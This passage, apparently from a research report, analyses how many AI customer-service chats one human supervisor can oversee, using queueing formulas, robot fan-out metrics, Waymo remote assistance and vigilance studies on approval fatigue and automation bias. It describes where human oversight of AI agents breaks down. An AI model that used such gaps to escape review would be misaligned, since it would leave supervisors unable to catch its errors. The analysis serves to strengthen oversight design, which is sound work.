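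Quality may suffer well before throughput does. When Altman's workers had more customers, they wrote shorter messages and finished chats in fewer turns, and he thinks they may have been hurrying to close cases. The lower rate of solved problems in *When More Is Less* suggests that hurrying can leave customers without a solution, though that was a different company. A manager who counted only closed chats per hour could easily miss the drop in quality.

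Help from AI can also lead people to divide their attention more. Alibaba's earlier assistant drafted replies for workers to send, and Ni and colleagues found that the best workers spent longer away from each chat when they had it. Their replies became slower, and more of their customers gave up or came back for more help.

The study closest to supervised AI is *When Human Multitasking Meets Agentic AI* (Chen, Yang and Fu, 2026), a short paper about a Chinese smart-home company where workers shared customer service with an AI partner. Difficult customers keep chats open longer, which makes multitasking look more harmful than it is. To account for this, the study uses short-term changes in how many sessions a worker's colleagues were completing, which affect her workload for reasons that should have little to do with her own customers.

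Each one-unit rise in multitasking added 1.7 seconds to the response delay and lowered customers' measured emotion by about 1.1%. Both effects are small, but they arose partly because busier workers divided the work with the AI less well, which is worrying. Presumably, the AI sometimes kept a case that a person should have taken, or a person took one that the AI should have kept. A supervisor with many conversations open may likewise get worse at choosing which ones to take over.

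### Unhappy customers as extra work

The number of open chats is a crude measure of workload, because some customers take far more work than others. Altman used two sentiment programs to score the emotion in each customer message. On the main scale, which ran from −4 to +4, a message from a customer "concerned about my credited miles" scored −1. When a message was one point more negative, the worker took about a fifth longer to send the next reply. That delay was 2.66 times the delay from an additional customer.

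That comparison overstates how much longer workers take to answer unhappy customers. When Altman sorted messages into negative, neutral and positive, workers answered positive ones 15% faster than neutral ones, and his figures imply that they answered negative ones only a few percent more slowly than neutral ones. So most of the effect comes from faster replies to pleased customers, perhaps because replying to a thank-you seldom takes much thought.

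Conversations with unhappy customers go on longer. A chat whose first message was one point more negative took about 1.7 more turns, or 17% of the average length. The chance that a chat would end at the next turn was about 20% after a neutral message and 8% after a mildly negative one.

Slow replies also make customers unhappier. Doubling the response time lowered the customer's next emotion score by 0.43 points, about half a standard deviation, after adjusting for the length of the worker's message and how far the chat had gone. Without those adjustments the drop was 0.06 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A worker with too many chats may therefore reply so slowly that some customers become difficult and take up more of her time.

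In Altman's data, positive messages were more common than negative ones. A supervisor who takes over chats because software has flagged the customer's mood will see more negative messages than positive ones. If a company limits her simultaneous chats based on how many workers can handle with ordinary customers, it will probably expect too much of her.

### One operator and several talking machines

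The Kyoto experiments come closer to live supervision because software gave most of the replies. In *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations* (Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2021), one operator looked after three spoken conversations at once. The software played an attentive listener, who says little and encourages the other person to keep talking.

In earlier systems, the operator usually had to notice trouble unaided, or the software reacted to a fixed phrase such as "That is not right". The Kyoto system instead checked every minute whether the operator should move to another conversation. It looked first for a user who had been silent for ten seconds, then for a conversation in which a language model had judged more than half of the software's recent replies inappropriate. Last, it looked for signs that the user was losing interest, such as saying little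 of substance. The models for the second and third checks were right only about 70% of the time. Before each switch, the operator got ten seconds' notice and saw the reason.

Nine students tried this version, and nine others talked to the software alone. The first group gave higher scores for qualities such as understanding, smoothness and satisfaction. Groups this small can show that the arrangement works, but not how much it helps. The trial also did not include a comparison with a human listener.

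In the paper's example, the software switches the operator from helping a user who has fallen silent to another user who has been getting inappropriate replies. So even with three conversations, an operator may have to leave one before the problem is solved. Kawahara and colleagues suggest that, in an extremely simple case, one operator could serve five customers if software handled 80% of the dialogue. That works only if the customers need the operator at different times. If each customer needs a person 20% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need one at the same moment about 26% of the time.

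A second Kyoto system left the choice to the operator. In *Simultaneous Job Interview System Using Multiple Semi-autonomous Agents* (Kawai, Muraki and colleagues, 2022), software asked three applicants standard questions while one interviewer watched. The interviewer could interrupt any of them to ask a follow-up question, then hand the applicant back to the software. The screen showed keywords from each answer and a score for how appropriate, concrete and brief it was.

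The score alone could not determine which applicants to speak to. The researchers suggest choosing those with high scores in a real interview and those with low scores when the system is used for practice.

Thirty students tried both this system and a version without the interviewer. Their feeling of being listened to by the interviewer rose from 3.29 to 4.14 on a five-point scale, and their feeling of being understood rose from 3.11 to 3.64. They were also more nervous, which one student welcomed as realistic. Ratings for smoothness and naturalness hardly changed. The paper does not report how often the interviewer broke in, and no group had a human interviewer throughout.

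### What happened when software prompted the operator

The most detailed Kyoto study tested prompts to take over, but with only one conversation at a time. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) first ran pilot trials in which operators decided for themselves when to step in. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the conversations no higher than those with software alone. The researchers suspect that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or couldn't tell when to do it.

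The researchers then added a message to the screen that asked the operator to take over and gave the reason. Any of four conditions set it off:

- The user was silent for more than four seconds.
- The user gave two very short answers in a row.
- The software gave three stock replies in a row, such as "I see".
- The software's last four replies contained no expression of feeling and no follow-up question.

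Twenty students had an eight-minute session with this version, twenty talked to the software alone, and twenty talked to a human operator who spoke through the same animated character. In the first group, the operator could step in only when prompted. This happened a median of 4.5 times per session (range 0 to 14), and the operator spoke for about three seconds each time.

Sessions with prompts scored higher than sessions with software alone on all five measures, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest in the conversation. The main benefit seems to have been fewer very low ratings. Students rated the human operator highest on every measure. Of the 16 who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that the takeovers improved the conversation.

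The students in the prompted group knew beforehand that a person would be listening, which alone could have made the machine seem more interested in them. Four of them never heard from the operator. To separate the effect of knowing someone was listening from the effect of the operator stepping in, the researchers would have needed another group with a listener who never stepped in. The same operator handled every prompted session and knew the purpose of the experiment, so other operators might do less well.

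The takeovers lasted three seconds, and speaking took up only about 4% of each session, but the operator had been able to follow everything that came before and sometimes had to wait for a suitable moment to speak. With 12 such conversations, prompts would arrive about every nine seconds, and the operator would have heard very little of what led up to them. The short speaking time therefore doesn't show that one operator could handle a great many conversations.

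The reluctance in the pilot trials may not be universal. At Alibaba, supervisors took over about one AI chat in eight without any prompt. These supervisors were customer service workers who knew the job and were responsible for the chat, while the Kyoto operators were trying out an unfamiliar system. Prompts may matter most for supervisors who are new or who feel the conversation is someone else's responsibility.

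### The cost of switching

To help, a supervisor has to know who the customer is, what he wants, and what the AI agent has already promised and tried. A chat worker with three customers wrote about half of each conversation and probably looked at it a minute or two ago, but a supervisor may have to help with a conversation she has never opened.

A conversation summary should list promises and failed attempts to fix the problem. Suppose an AI agent has had a broadband customer restart his router twice, without success, and has promised him an engineer on Thursday. A supervisor who misses the failed restarts may ask for a third. If she misses the promise, she may book another engineer for Friday, and the customer will take a day off work for each visit.

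Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Load Influence Response Time of Service Agents*, found in 145,995 chats that workers took longer to reply when customers gave them more information. A supervisor would presumably slow down more, because those workers already knew the case and the supervisor would have to catch up on it.

After a takeover, the supervisor has to catch up again on her other conversations, which have continued without her. If she has 12 in total, spending ten seconds on each of the other 11 takes nearly two minutes, about as long as a short takeover. If she skips this, she depends entirely on the software to notice anything that went wrong while she was away.

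Design can make switching between conversations somewhat easier. Kawahara and colleagues argue that software should give the operator a concise summary when they switch, and keep the conversation going if the operator isn't free. Their ten seconds' notice also helps, because the operator can start reading before having to speak. But the software can give notice only when it predicts a problem, so notice can't help when a customer suddenly demands a person.

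### Watching compared with typing

Watching a conversation takes much less work than conducting it, since a supervisor writes nothing unless she steps in. An average Alibaba chat takes about a fifth as long to read as to answer, so on reading time alone a supervisor could follow about five times as many chats as a worker can answer. Writing takes up much of a worker's time. In Altman's data, doubling the length of a reply increased response time by about 45%.

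The supervisor also knows less about each conversation. A worker has to understand a customer's message well enough to reply, and the customer will often correct her if she gets it wrong, but a supervisor can misread the same message and never find out. The fivefold advantage also disappears once a chat needs help, because the supervisor then has to read what she missed and write to the customer like any other worker.

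Chat workers can easily tell where to look next because they can see which customers are waiting for a reply. An AI agent replies within seconds, whether its answer is right or wrong, so its supervisor sees no backlog of unanswered messages. She can leave a failing chat unread from start to finish without the customer complaining about the wait.

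## How many conversations one person can cover

Supervising AI chats is in some ways more like overseeing several robots than like answering chats, because each conversation continues without the supervisor until something goes wrong. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can run, and call centres have long used another for how long customers wait when all staff are busy. Together, the formulas give a rough limit on how many AI conversations one person can cover.

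### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away, which they call neglect time. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again, and most of that is thinking, not pressing buttons. In their simplest example, a robot drives in whatever direction it is given until it meets a tree, then stops. If it drives for 50 seconds on average and takes ten seconds to redirect, it needs a sixth of the operator's attention, so she can run six of them. In general,

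fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

where the extra one is the robot she is dealing with at the moment.

In customer service, the equivalent of a robot is a slot on the supervisor's screen that takes a new chat whenever one ends. Suppose a slot runs for 40 minutes before a chat needs her, and each takeover lasts four minutes. At Alibaba's average chat length, roughly one chat in six would need a person. Her fan-out is then 40 ÷ 4 + 1, or 11.

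Measured fan-out tends to be lower than the formula predicts. The more robots an operator has, the more she has to remember about each, so every interaction takes longer. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* measured how many simulated robots one person could use in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in that study, but found no such plateau in some other tasks.

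Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can raise neglect time just by making the robot slower. Likewise, if an AI agent takes twice as long over each conversation, half as many go wrong per hour. The supervisor can then have twice as many on her screen, but the number of customers served per hour stays the same. A vendor's claim about how many conversations one person can supervise "at once" therefore means little without their length.

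They also warn that a robot speeding towards its target but heading into a dead end looks effective until it has to turn back. An AI agent that confidently explains the wrong refund policy also looks effective, so a neglect time based on how the chat appears would be far too long.

### Adding the time spent waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish two reasons why she might not. She may know that a robot needs help but be busy with another, or she may not have noticed. Both waits go into the bottom of the fraction:

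fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait in the queue + wait to be noticed) + 1

If a failing chat goes unnoticed for one minute and then waits three more minutes for the supervisor to finish elsewhere, the fan-out drops from 11 to 6.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied a highly automated system managed by exception, meaning the operator steps in only where needed. Delays in noticing new situations cut the number of vehicles an operator could handle by 36%, compared with a model that left waiting out, even though this arrangement should have minimized waiting. Traffic-light supervision is also management by exception, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid this loss.

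One person can supervise a few machines at once with little loss in performance. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots moving objects in a crowded space without grasping them. The paper compared 40 runs with one robot at a time against ten runs with four at once. Each run was limited to five minutes, so guiding 20 robots could take up to 100 minutes one at a time, but only 25 in groups of four. With four at once, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for the person's input.

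Average workload can make it look safer than it is for one person to supervise more conversations. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent helping one robot in training, then estimated that ten would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that this average puts no limit on how many alerts arrive together or how long they wait. Estimating those requires queueing theory.

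### One supervisor with thirty chats

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor has 30 AI chats on her screen. Each lasts 462 seconds, and a new chat replaces each one that ends, so she covers about 234 chats an hour. When a chat needs her, she spends 248 seconds on it. Both durations are averages for all chats in Alibaba's experiment, used here as stand-ins.

In that experiment, people took over from the AI agent in 65% of its chats. At that rate, 30 simultaneous chats would produce 152 takeovers an hour, enough work for about 10.5 people.

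How many could she manage? Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, uses the standard formula for a queue with several servers:

mean wait = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of supervisors, μ is how many takeovers each can complete per hour (3,600 ÷ 248, or 14.5), λ is how many takeovers arrive per hour, and P is the chance that every supervisor is busy when a takeover arrives. With a single supervisor, P is the share of her time that takeovers fill.

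| Chats that need a person | Takeovers per hour | Supervisor's time filled | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1.6 | 11% | 30 seconds |
| 2% | 4.7 | 32% | 2 minutes |
| 4.3% | 10 | 70% | nearly 10 minutes |
| 5% | 12 | 81% | 17 minutes |
| 6.2% or more | 14.5 or more | all of it | grows without limit |

When a lone supervisor is busy 70% of the time, the mean wait is longer than the average chat, though a manager would probably be happy with that load. Takeovers arrive at random, so several sometimes come close together, and the supervisor can't hand any of them to a colleague.

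The AI agent would have to finish more than 99% of its chats alone to keep the mean wait down to 30 seconds. Even then, the mean understates the delay for customers who have to wait. About 89% of those who need help would get it at once, and the other 11% would wait more than four and a half minutes on average.

None of this includes false alarms. Checking them would take another third of her hour at the middle setting of the detector described earlier.

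The 248-second figure is at the upper end of the earlier estimate of two to four minutes for a takeover. If takeovers lasted half as long, the supervisor could keep the mean wait at 30 seconds with 2.4% of chats needing her instead of 0.7%. If 8.7% of chats needed her, she would be busy 70% of the time and the mean wait would be nearly five minutes. This is a real improvement, but it still requires an AI agent that rarely needs help.

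### Ten supervisors with three hundred chats

If ten supervisors share 300 chats, and any free supervisor can take the next one that needs a person, the mean wait falls from nearly ten minutes to about 18 seconds. The ratio is still 30 to one, 4.3% of chats still need help, and each supervisor is still busy 70% of the time.

The gain comes from letting any free supervisor take any customer. When ten supervisors each have their own 30 chats, a customer may wait for one of them while others are idle. In the pool, a customer waits only if all ten are busy, which happens about 22% of the time. With a mean wait of 30 seconds, the pool could handle an escalation rate of just over 4.6%, about seven times what a lone supervisor could.

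A small company can't copy this because it doesn't have 300 chats. A large company may also lose the benefit by splitting its supervisors into teams for billing, deliveries and returns, each with its own queue.

Pooling also means that the person who takes over a chat has probably never seen it. If she spends an extra 38 seconds reading, the earlier estimate of the time needed to read a transcript of the last minute of a call, takeovers fill 81% of the team's time and the mean wait rises from 18 seconds to about a minute. A good summary on the screen would reduce the reading time and so shorten the wait for everyone in the queue.

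### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that takeovers arrive at random and independently of one another, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. If every takeover lasted exactly 248 seconds, the lone supervisor's mean wait at 70% load would be about half as long. If a few disputes lasted half an hour, the mean wait could be much longer.

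Third, the formula assumes that a supervisor finishes one takeover before starting the next, but chat workers handle several chats at once. A supervisor could greet a second customer while the first is typing, so the second would get a first reply sooner than the formula predicts. But the 248 seconds count only time spent actively on the chat, so overlapping chats doesn't reduce the total work, and both customers would wait longer between replies. The formula also assumes that customers wait indefinitely. In practice some leave, which shortens the queue but means they weren't helped.

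The assumption that chats fail independently is the most dangerous, because AI agents share instructions, software and sources. Suppose the company posts a refund policy with the wrong deadline, and one chat in five concerns refunds. Then 60 of the 300 chats need a person at the same time. Ten idle supervisors could clear them in 25 minutes, but these ten are already busy 70% of the time. Their spare time is equivalent to three people, who would need about 83 minutes.

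Even that is too optimistic, because new customers keep asking about refunds. Until somebody corrects the text, about 468 more chats an hour will need a person, enough to occupy 32 supervisors. Pooling doesn't help here, since every chat in the pool depends on the same text.

The calculation also supposes that the software notices, but a check against the company's own policy text would pass every wrong reply.

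The chats should be handled together. Someone has to correct the text or stop the AI agent from handling refunds, then contact the customers who have already received the wrong answer. A supervisor working through 60 separate takeovers may not realise that they share a cause, so the dashboard should show her when many flags concern the same topic. She also needs the authority to stop the agent from handling that topic.

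### When nobody can answer in time

Besanson's design includes a rule for overload. Every kind of action that needs a person's decision must have a "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still undo the action without compounding losses. If nobody can answer before the window closes, the system must treat the request as denied. "Escalation without a bound is not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy," Besanson writes. If unanswered requests went ahead instead, the AI would act without supervision when supervisors were busiest.

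In Besanson's worked example, an AI agent tries to place an order worth at least €50,000. Managers have 600 seconds to approve, reject or change the order, and it lapses if they don't respond. If they change it, it must pass the automatic checks again before it goes out, in case the change introduced an error.

The queue determines how often such a rule takes effect. Suppose requests follow the same pattern of arrivals and durations as the takeovers above. About a third would wait more than 600 seconds and lapse with a lone supervisor who is busy 70% of the time, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 in the pool of ten. Ten minutes is a long time in a chat, but if the window were two minutes, 61% would lapse with the lone supervisor and 5% in the pool.

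When waits are too long, Besanson suggests adding staff, blocking the action outright or escalating earlier. Escalating earlier gives people more time to respond, but Besanson notes that a more sensitive trigger also sends more requests into the queue. Besanson tested the design only in a simulated purchasing task, so the rule is supported by reasoning but not by evidence from working supervisors.

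In a customer chat, "denied" should mean only that the action has not gone ahead. The AI agent should not tell the customer her refund has been refused, because nobody has decided that. In a safe hold for the two kettles, the $120 would stay in the company's account, and the agent would tell the customer that a person has to check the amount and give her a time by which she will hear back. The agent could keep helping with other matters, such as where to send the cracked kettle, but should stop discussing the amount.

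Doing nothing can be unsafe. If a customer reports a stolen bank card, leaving it active during a hold could cost her far more than temporarily blocking it. If someone describes chest pain to an insurer's AI agent, the agent should tell him to call the emergency services, whether or not a supervisor is free. A company has to choose the safe default for each kind of case in advance, since an overloaded supervisor can't choose it during the chat.

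Holds also only postpone work until later in the day. If a company never staffs the callbacks, its customers wait longer and still get no help.

### Why driverless taxis can manage with fewer people

Remote staff for driverless taxis show that one person can cover many cars under the right conditions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person.

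The true ratio is lower, because not every car is on the road at once. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. If cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or roughly 20 for each worker. Some of the 70 workers also have other duties, such as dealing with the police after a collision.

Waymo keeps its official ratio of workers to cars confidential, according to its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). It also doesn't disclose how often cars request help. Markey had asked seven companies the same question, and all of them refused to answer, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The public figures are 70 people on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, so remote staff can spend at most about 106 seconds per ride on average, even if they never pause. Based on the stand-in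 figures, each of Alibaba's AI chats needed about 161 seconds of a person's time.

Waymo's cars send a question to its workers when they encounter something ambiguous, so the workers don't have to watch the cars for trouble. Any free worker who is certified for that type of question can answer. This gives the company a large pool of workers to draw on, and problems are noticed almost immediately, at least when the car detects them. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and then the worker can help another car. Waymo says that in most cases the car solves the problem before anyone answers.

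The car also remains in control and can reject the advice. If it loses its connection to the remote staff, it can find a place to pull over. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if a request goes unanswered. This is much like Besanson's rule, with pulling off the road as the default. A long queue then delays passengers but shouldn't put them in danger.

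Another robotaxi company, Zoox, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if they have too much to do. Exotel's manual describes a similar limit for AI conversations.

Chats differ in nearly all these respects. An AI agent often fails to detect its own mistakes, so it doesn't request help. A takeover lasts minutes, because the supervisor has to finish the job instead of answering one question. A customer whose chat stops gets annoyed and may be harder to help by the time somebody joins. A company could copy some of Waymo's design by having the AI agent send supervisors short, specific questions, as GetVocal's product does.

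Quick answers can also be wrong. The senator's report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. All the companies had claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Reported escalation rates

The table applies the same durations to escalation rates from earlier sections. The last column assumes a team large enough to keep waits short while everyone is busy 70% of the time, so its figures are optimistic for small companies.

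| Who reports the rate | Chats that need a person | People's work in 30 chats | Chats per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, on Alibaba in 2024 | 65% | 10.5 | 2 |
| Borovkov and colleagues, on T-Tech's support system | 55% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Sharma of Exotel, imagined first month | 35% | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Stoianov and colleagues, on T-Tech's referral questions | 19% | 3.1 | 7 |
| Sharma of Exotel, imagined twelfth month | 12% | 1.9 | 11 |

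The two T-Tech rates come from the company's own teams. The rates in the table also measure slightly different things, because a conversation that the AI doesn't finish may go to an ordinary worker rather than a supervisor.

None of them supports dozens of chats per person. For one person to cover 24 chats, no more than about 5.4% of chats could need a takeover, or 10.9% if takeovers lasted two minutes. Even Exotel's imagined AI agent, after a year of learning, slightly exceeds the 10.9% limit. An AI agent that handled only very simple questions might well stay within it.

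A company could also reach the ratio by dividing the job. A supervisor who only opens flagged chats and passes them to other workers needs about 53 seconds for each, on the earlier estimate, so she could cover 30 chats even if 20% of them needed a person. Finishing the flagged chats would take between four and five more people, with everyone busy 70% of the time. The whole team would then be nearly six people, although a vendor could truthfully say that one person oversees all 30 chats. That is still far fewer than the 23 or so people the same chats would need without the AI agent.

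## What happens to attention when most conversations are green

Staffing formulas assume that a supervisor works at the same rate all day, is as alert in the fourth hour of a shift as in the first, and takes the hundredth approval request as seriously as the first. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people in similar jobs, such as radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists, and have found at least four ways attention lapses. Two mainly affect green conversations: people notice less the longer they watch, and they tend to miss rare events. Frequent false alarms make people respond less to the next alarm, which is a problem for reds. People also accept a machine's proposal even when the evidence contradicts it, which is a problem for approval requests.

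### Long watches and rare failures

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed signals. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial one step at a time. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the other three. Most of the decline had happened by the second half-hour, long before a normal shift would end.

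A double step on Mackworth's dial lasted only a moment, so someone whose mind had wandered could not go back and look. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening medical images is different, because each image stays in view until the person moves on. Listening to live calls is more like watching the dial, and reading chats is more like screening.

Screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, see-through photographs. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%, and they were quicker to decide that a picture contained nothing.

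Failures in green conversations are about that rare. They make up 1.2% of greens at the middle setting of the detector described earlier, and less at the loose setting. A better detector leaves fewer failures among the greens, but it probably also makes a supervisor worse at finding the ones that remain.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed far fewer.

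The rarity of each kind of failure also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor who is used to catching AI agents that repeat themselves may still overlook one that refunds the wrong number of items.

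Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity hardly changed how well people could tell a target from other objects, but it made them much more inclined to say no target was there. (Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have inflated the average.) The shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. A supervisor seldom gets such feedback on a green chat, so laboratory studies may overstate her difficulty. But radiologists don't usually get immediate feedback either, and they still missed nearly a third of the cancers.

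None of these people were reading conversations. Anyone who looks straight at a gun in a suitcase will probably recognise it, but a supervisor can read about a $120 refund without realising that it should be $60. The direction of the effect probably carries over to a contact centre, but the percentages don't.

### Alarms that are often false

In a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, 32 students did a tracking task while also monitoring a system for faults, some of them with help from an automatic alarm. One group's alarm often went off when there was no fault, and another's often stayed silent when there was one. The false alarms did more harm overall. They made students respond less to the alarm when it went off and trust its silence less. Missed faults seemed to affect only their trust in its silence.

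On a traffic-light screen, responding to an alarm means opening a red, and trusting silence means leaving a green alone. When only 30% of flags are right, as in the earlier example, a supervisor will probably open the next red more slowly, and she may also spend time checking greens she would otherwise have skipped. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this slowdown for customer conversations. A correct red can also get a half-hearted response if it arrives late, as apparently happened at Alibaba.

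When a system is mostly reliable and rarely raises an alert, people can stop checking for problems themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft using gauges that were always correct. Half of them also had a computer that monitored the gauges and alerted them when they needed to act. When the computer failed to flag an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students who had only the gauges. Both groups had the information on the screen, but the students with the computer had largely stopped looking for it.

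### Agreeing with the machine

The same computer sometimes gave students instructions that conflicted with the gauges, and they followed those instructions about 65% of the time. Psychologists call this automation bias. In the kettle chat, the customer's words "one of them is cracked" correspond to the gauges, and the request to refund $120 corresponds to the computer's instructions. The supervisor is in a worse position than the students because she can't see the customer's words unless she opens the chat.

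The largest recent test of this kind involved programmers using Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

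Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't hurt their own projects. A supervisor who has to answer for her employer's money may well do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that should have made them more careful.

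The drop from 17% to 5% may have happened because the testers were tired, like Mackworth's watchers, or because they had come to expect harmless prompts after seeing 50 of them. A break would help with tiredness but probably wouldn't change what they expected.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, about how they supervised AI agents that write software. Most of them almost never watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many took its plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. Some admitted they trusted the agent in programming languages or libraries they didn't know, because they couldn't judge its work. One developer read and approved every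 line because colleagues had to be able to rely on the code.

These shortcuts made some sense for the developers, who gave their agents small tasks and could test the results before anyone used them. A supervisor who reads only the AI agent's request is also trusting its plan, but a refund goes out as soon as she approves it. If she is new to insurance, she will probably trust the agent about policy terms for the same reason the developers trusted theirs about unfamiliar libraries.

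The problem may get worse the longer people do the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who mostly approve an AI agent's work gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. They draw on research into skill loss in other settings and don't test the claim on supervisors. They also warn that careless approvals can end up as training data. T-Tech, for example, trained its critic on workers' decisions to accept or correct the AI's suggestions. If those workers had approved mistakes, the critic would have learned to approve them too.

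### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

But careful reviewers also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is fine, and Anthropic itself says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The share of requests that a reviewer rejects is

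rejected = b × c + (1 − b) × f

where b is the share of requests that are wrong, c is the share of wrong requests she rejects, and f is the share of good requests she rejects by mistake. If she never rejects a good one, all of the following reviewers approve 97%:

| Requests that are wrong | Wrong requests she rejects | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | all of them | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 97% |
| 22% | 13.6% | 97% |

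The reviewer in the first row is perfect, and the one in the last row catches wrong requests only as often as Anthropic's testers did. Someone who rejected three requests in every hundred without reading any would also have an approval rate of 97%. A rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become careless or that the software is making fewer bad requests.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before a longer piece of work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise some requests more than others. That is plausible, but plans may also be worse than commands, and people can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Similarly, contact-centre supervisors might reject many goodwill payments and hardly any delivery refunds without being careless about the refunds.

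### How a contact centre could find out

Planted failures avoid this problem because the company knows the right answer in advance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe how airports use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain.

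A contact centre could test a supervisor's attention by replaying an old failing chat as if it were live, or by inserting a refund request that can't trigger a payment. Anthropic's study took the same precaution by changing only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run. The software should end the test as soon as the supervisor acts, because real customers may need her.

Planted failures test the supervisor, but they don't show how many real failures she and the software both miss. To estimate that number, a colleague with time to read has to check a fairly large random sample of greens. If 1.2% of greens are failing, a sample of 100 will contain no failures about three times in ten, and a manager could wrongly conclude that all is well. If the colleague reads 300 and finds none, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Reading 300 chats at 50 seconds each takes just over four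 hours, plus the time to look up policies and orders.

The time a supervisor takes to approve a request is easier to collect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people inspect fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the AI agent's work becomes more complicated.

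A very short approval time is more informative than a long one. A supervisor who approves the $120 refund in five seconds can't have read the chat. If she takes forty seconds, she may have read it, or she may have spent most of that time on another customer. Experienced supervisors also get faster for good reasons. Recording whether she opened the chat would help. Supervisors who know the company times them can wait before they click. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance.

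The company can also compare her decisions with a later independent check. Suppose she rejects 30 of 1,000 requests. A colleague who doesn't know her decisions reviews those 30 and agrees that 24 should have been stopped. He also checks 200 of the 970 she approved and finds four bad ones, which suggests about 19 among all 970. On that estimate, she caught 24 of 43 bad requests, or 56%. But because four is a small number, the total among her approvals could plausibly be anywhere from five to 49, so she could have caught as many as 83% of the bad requests or as few as 33%. Checking only her rejections would have shown that they were usually right, but not how many bad requests she missed.

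### Twenty planted failures, six caught

In another invented example, a supervisor has 30 chats on her screen and so covers about 234 an hour. Over several weeks, the company plants 20 failing chats, all marked green, and she steps in on six.

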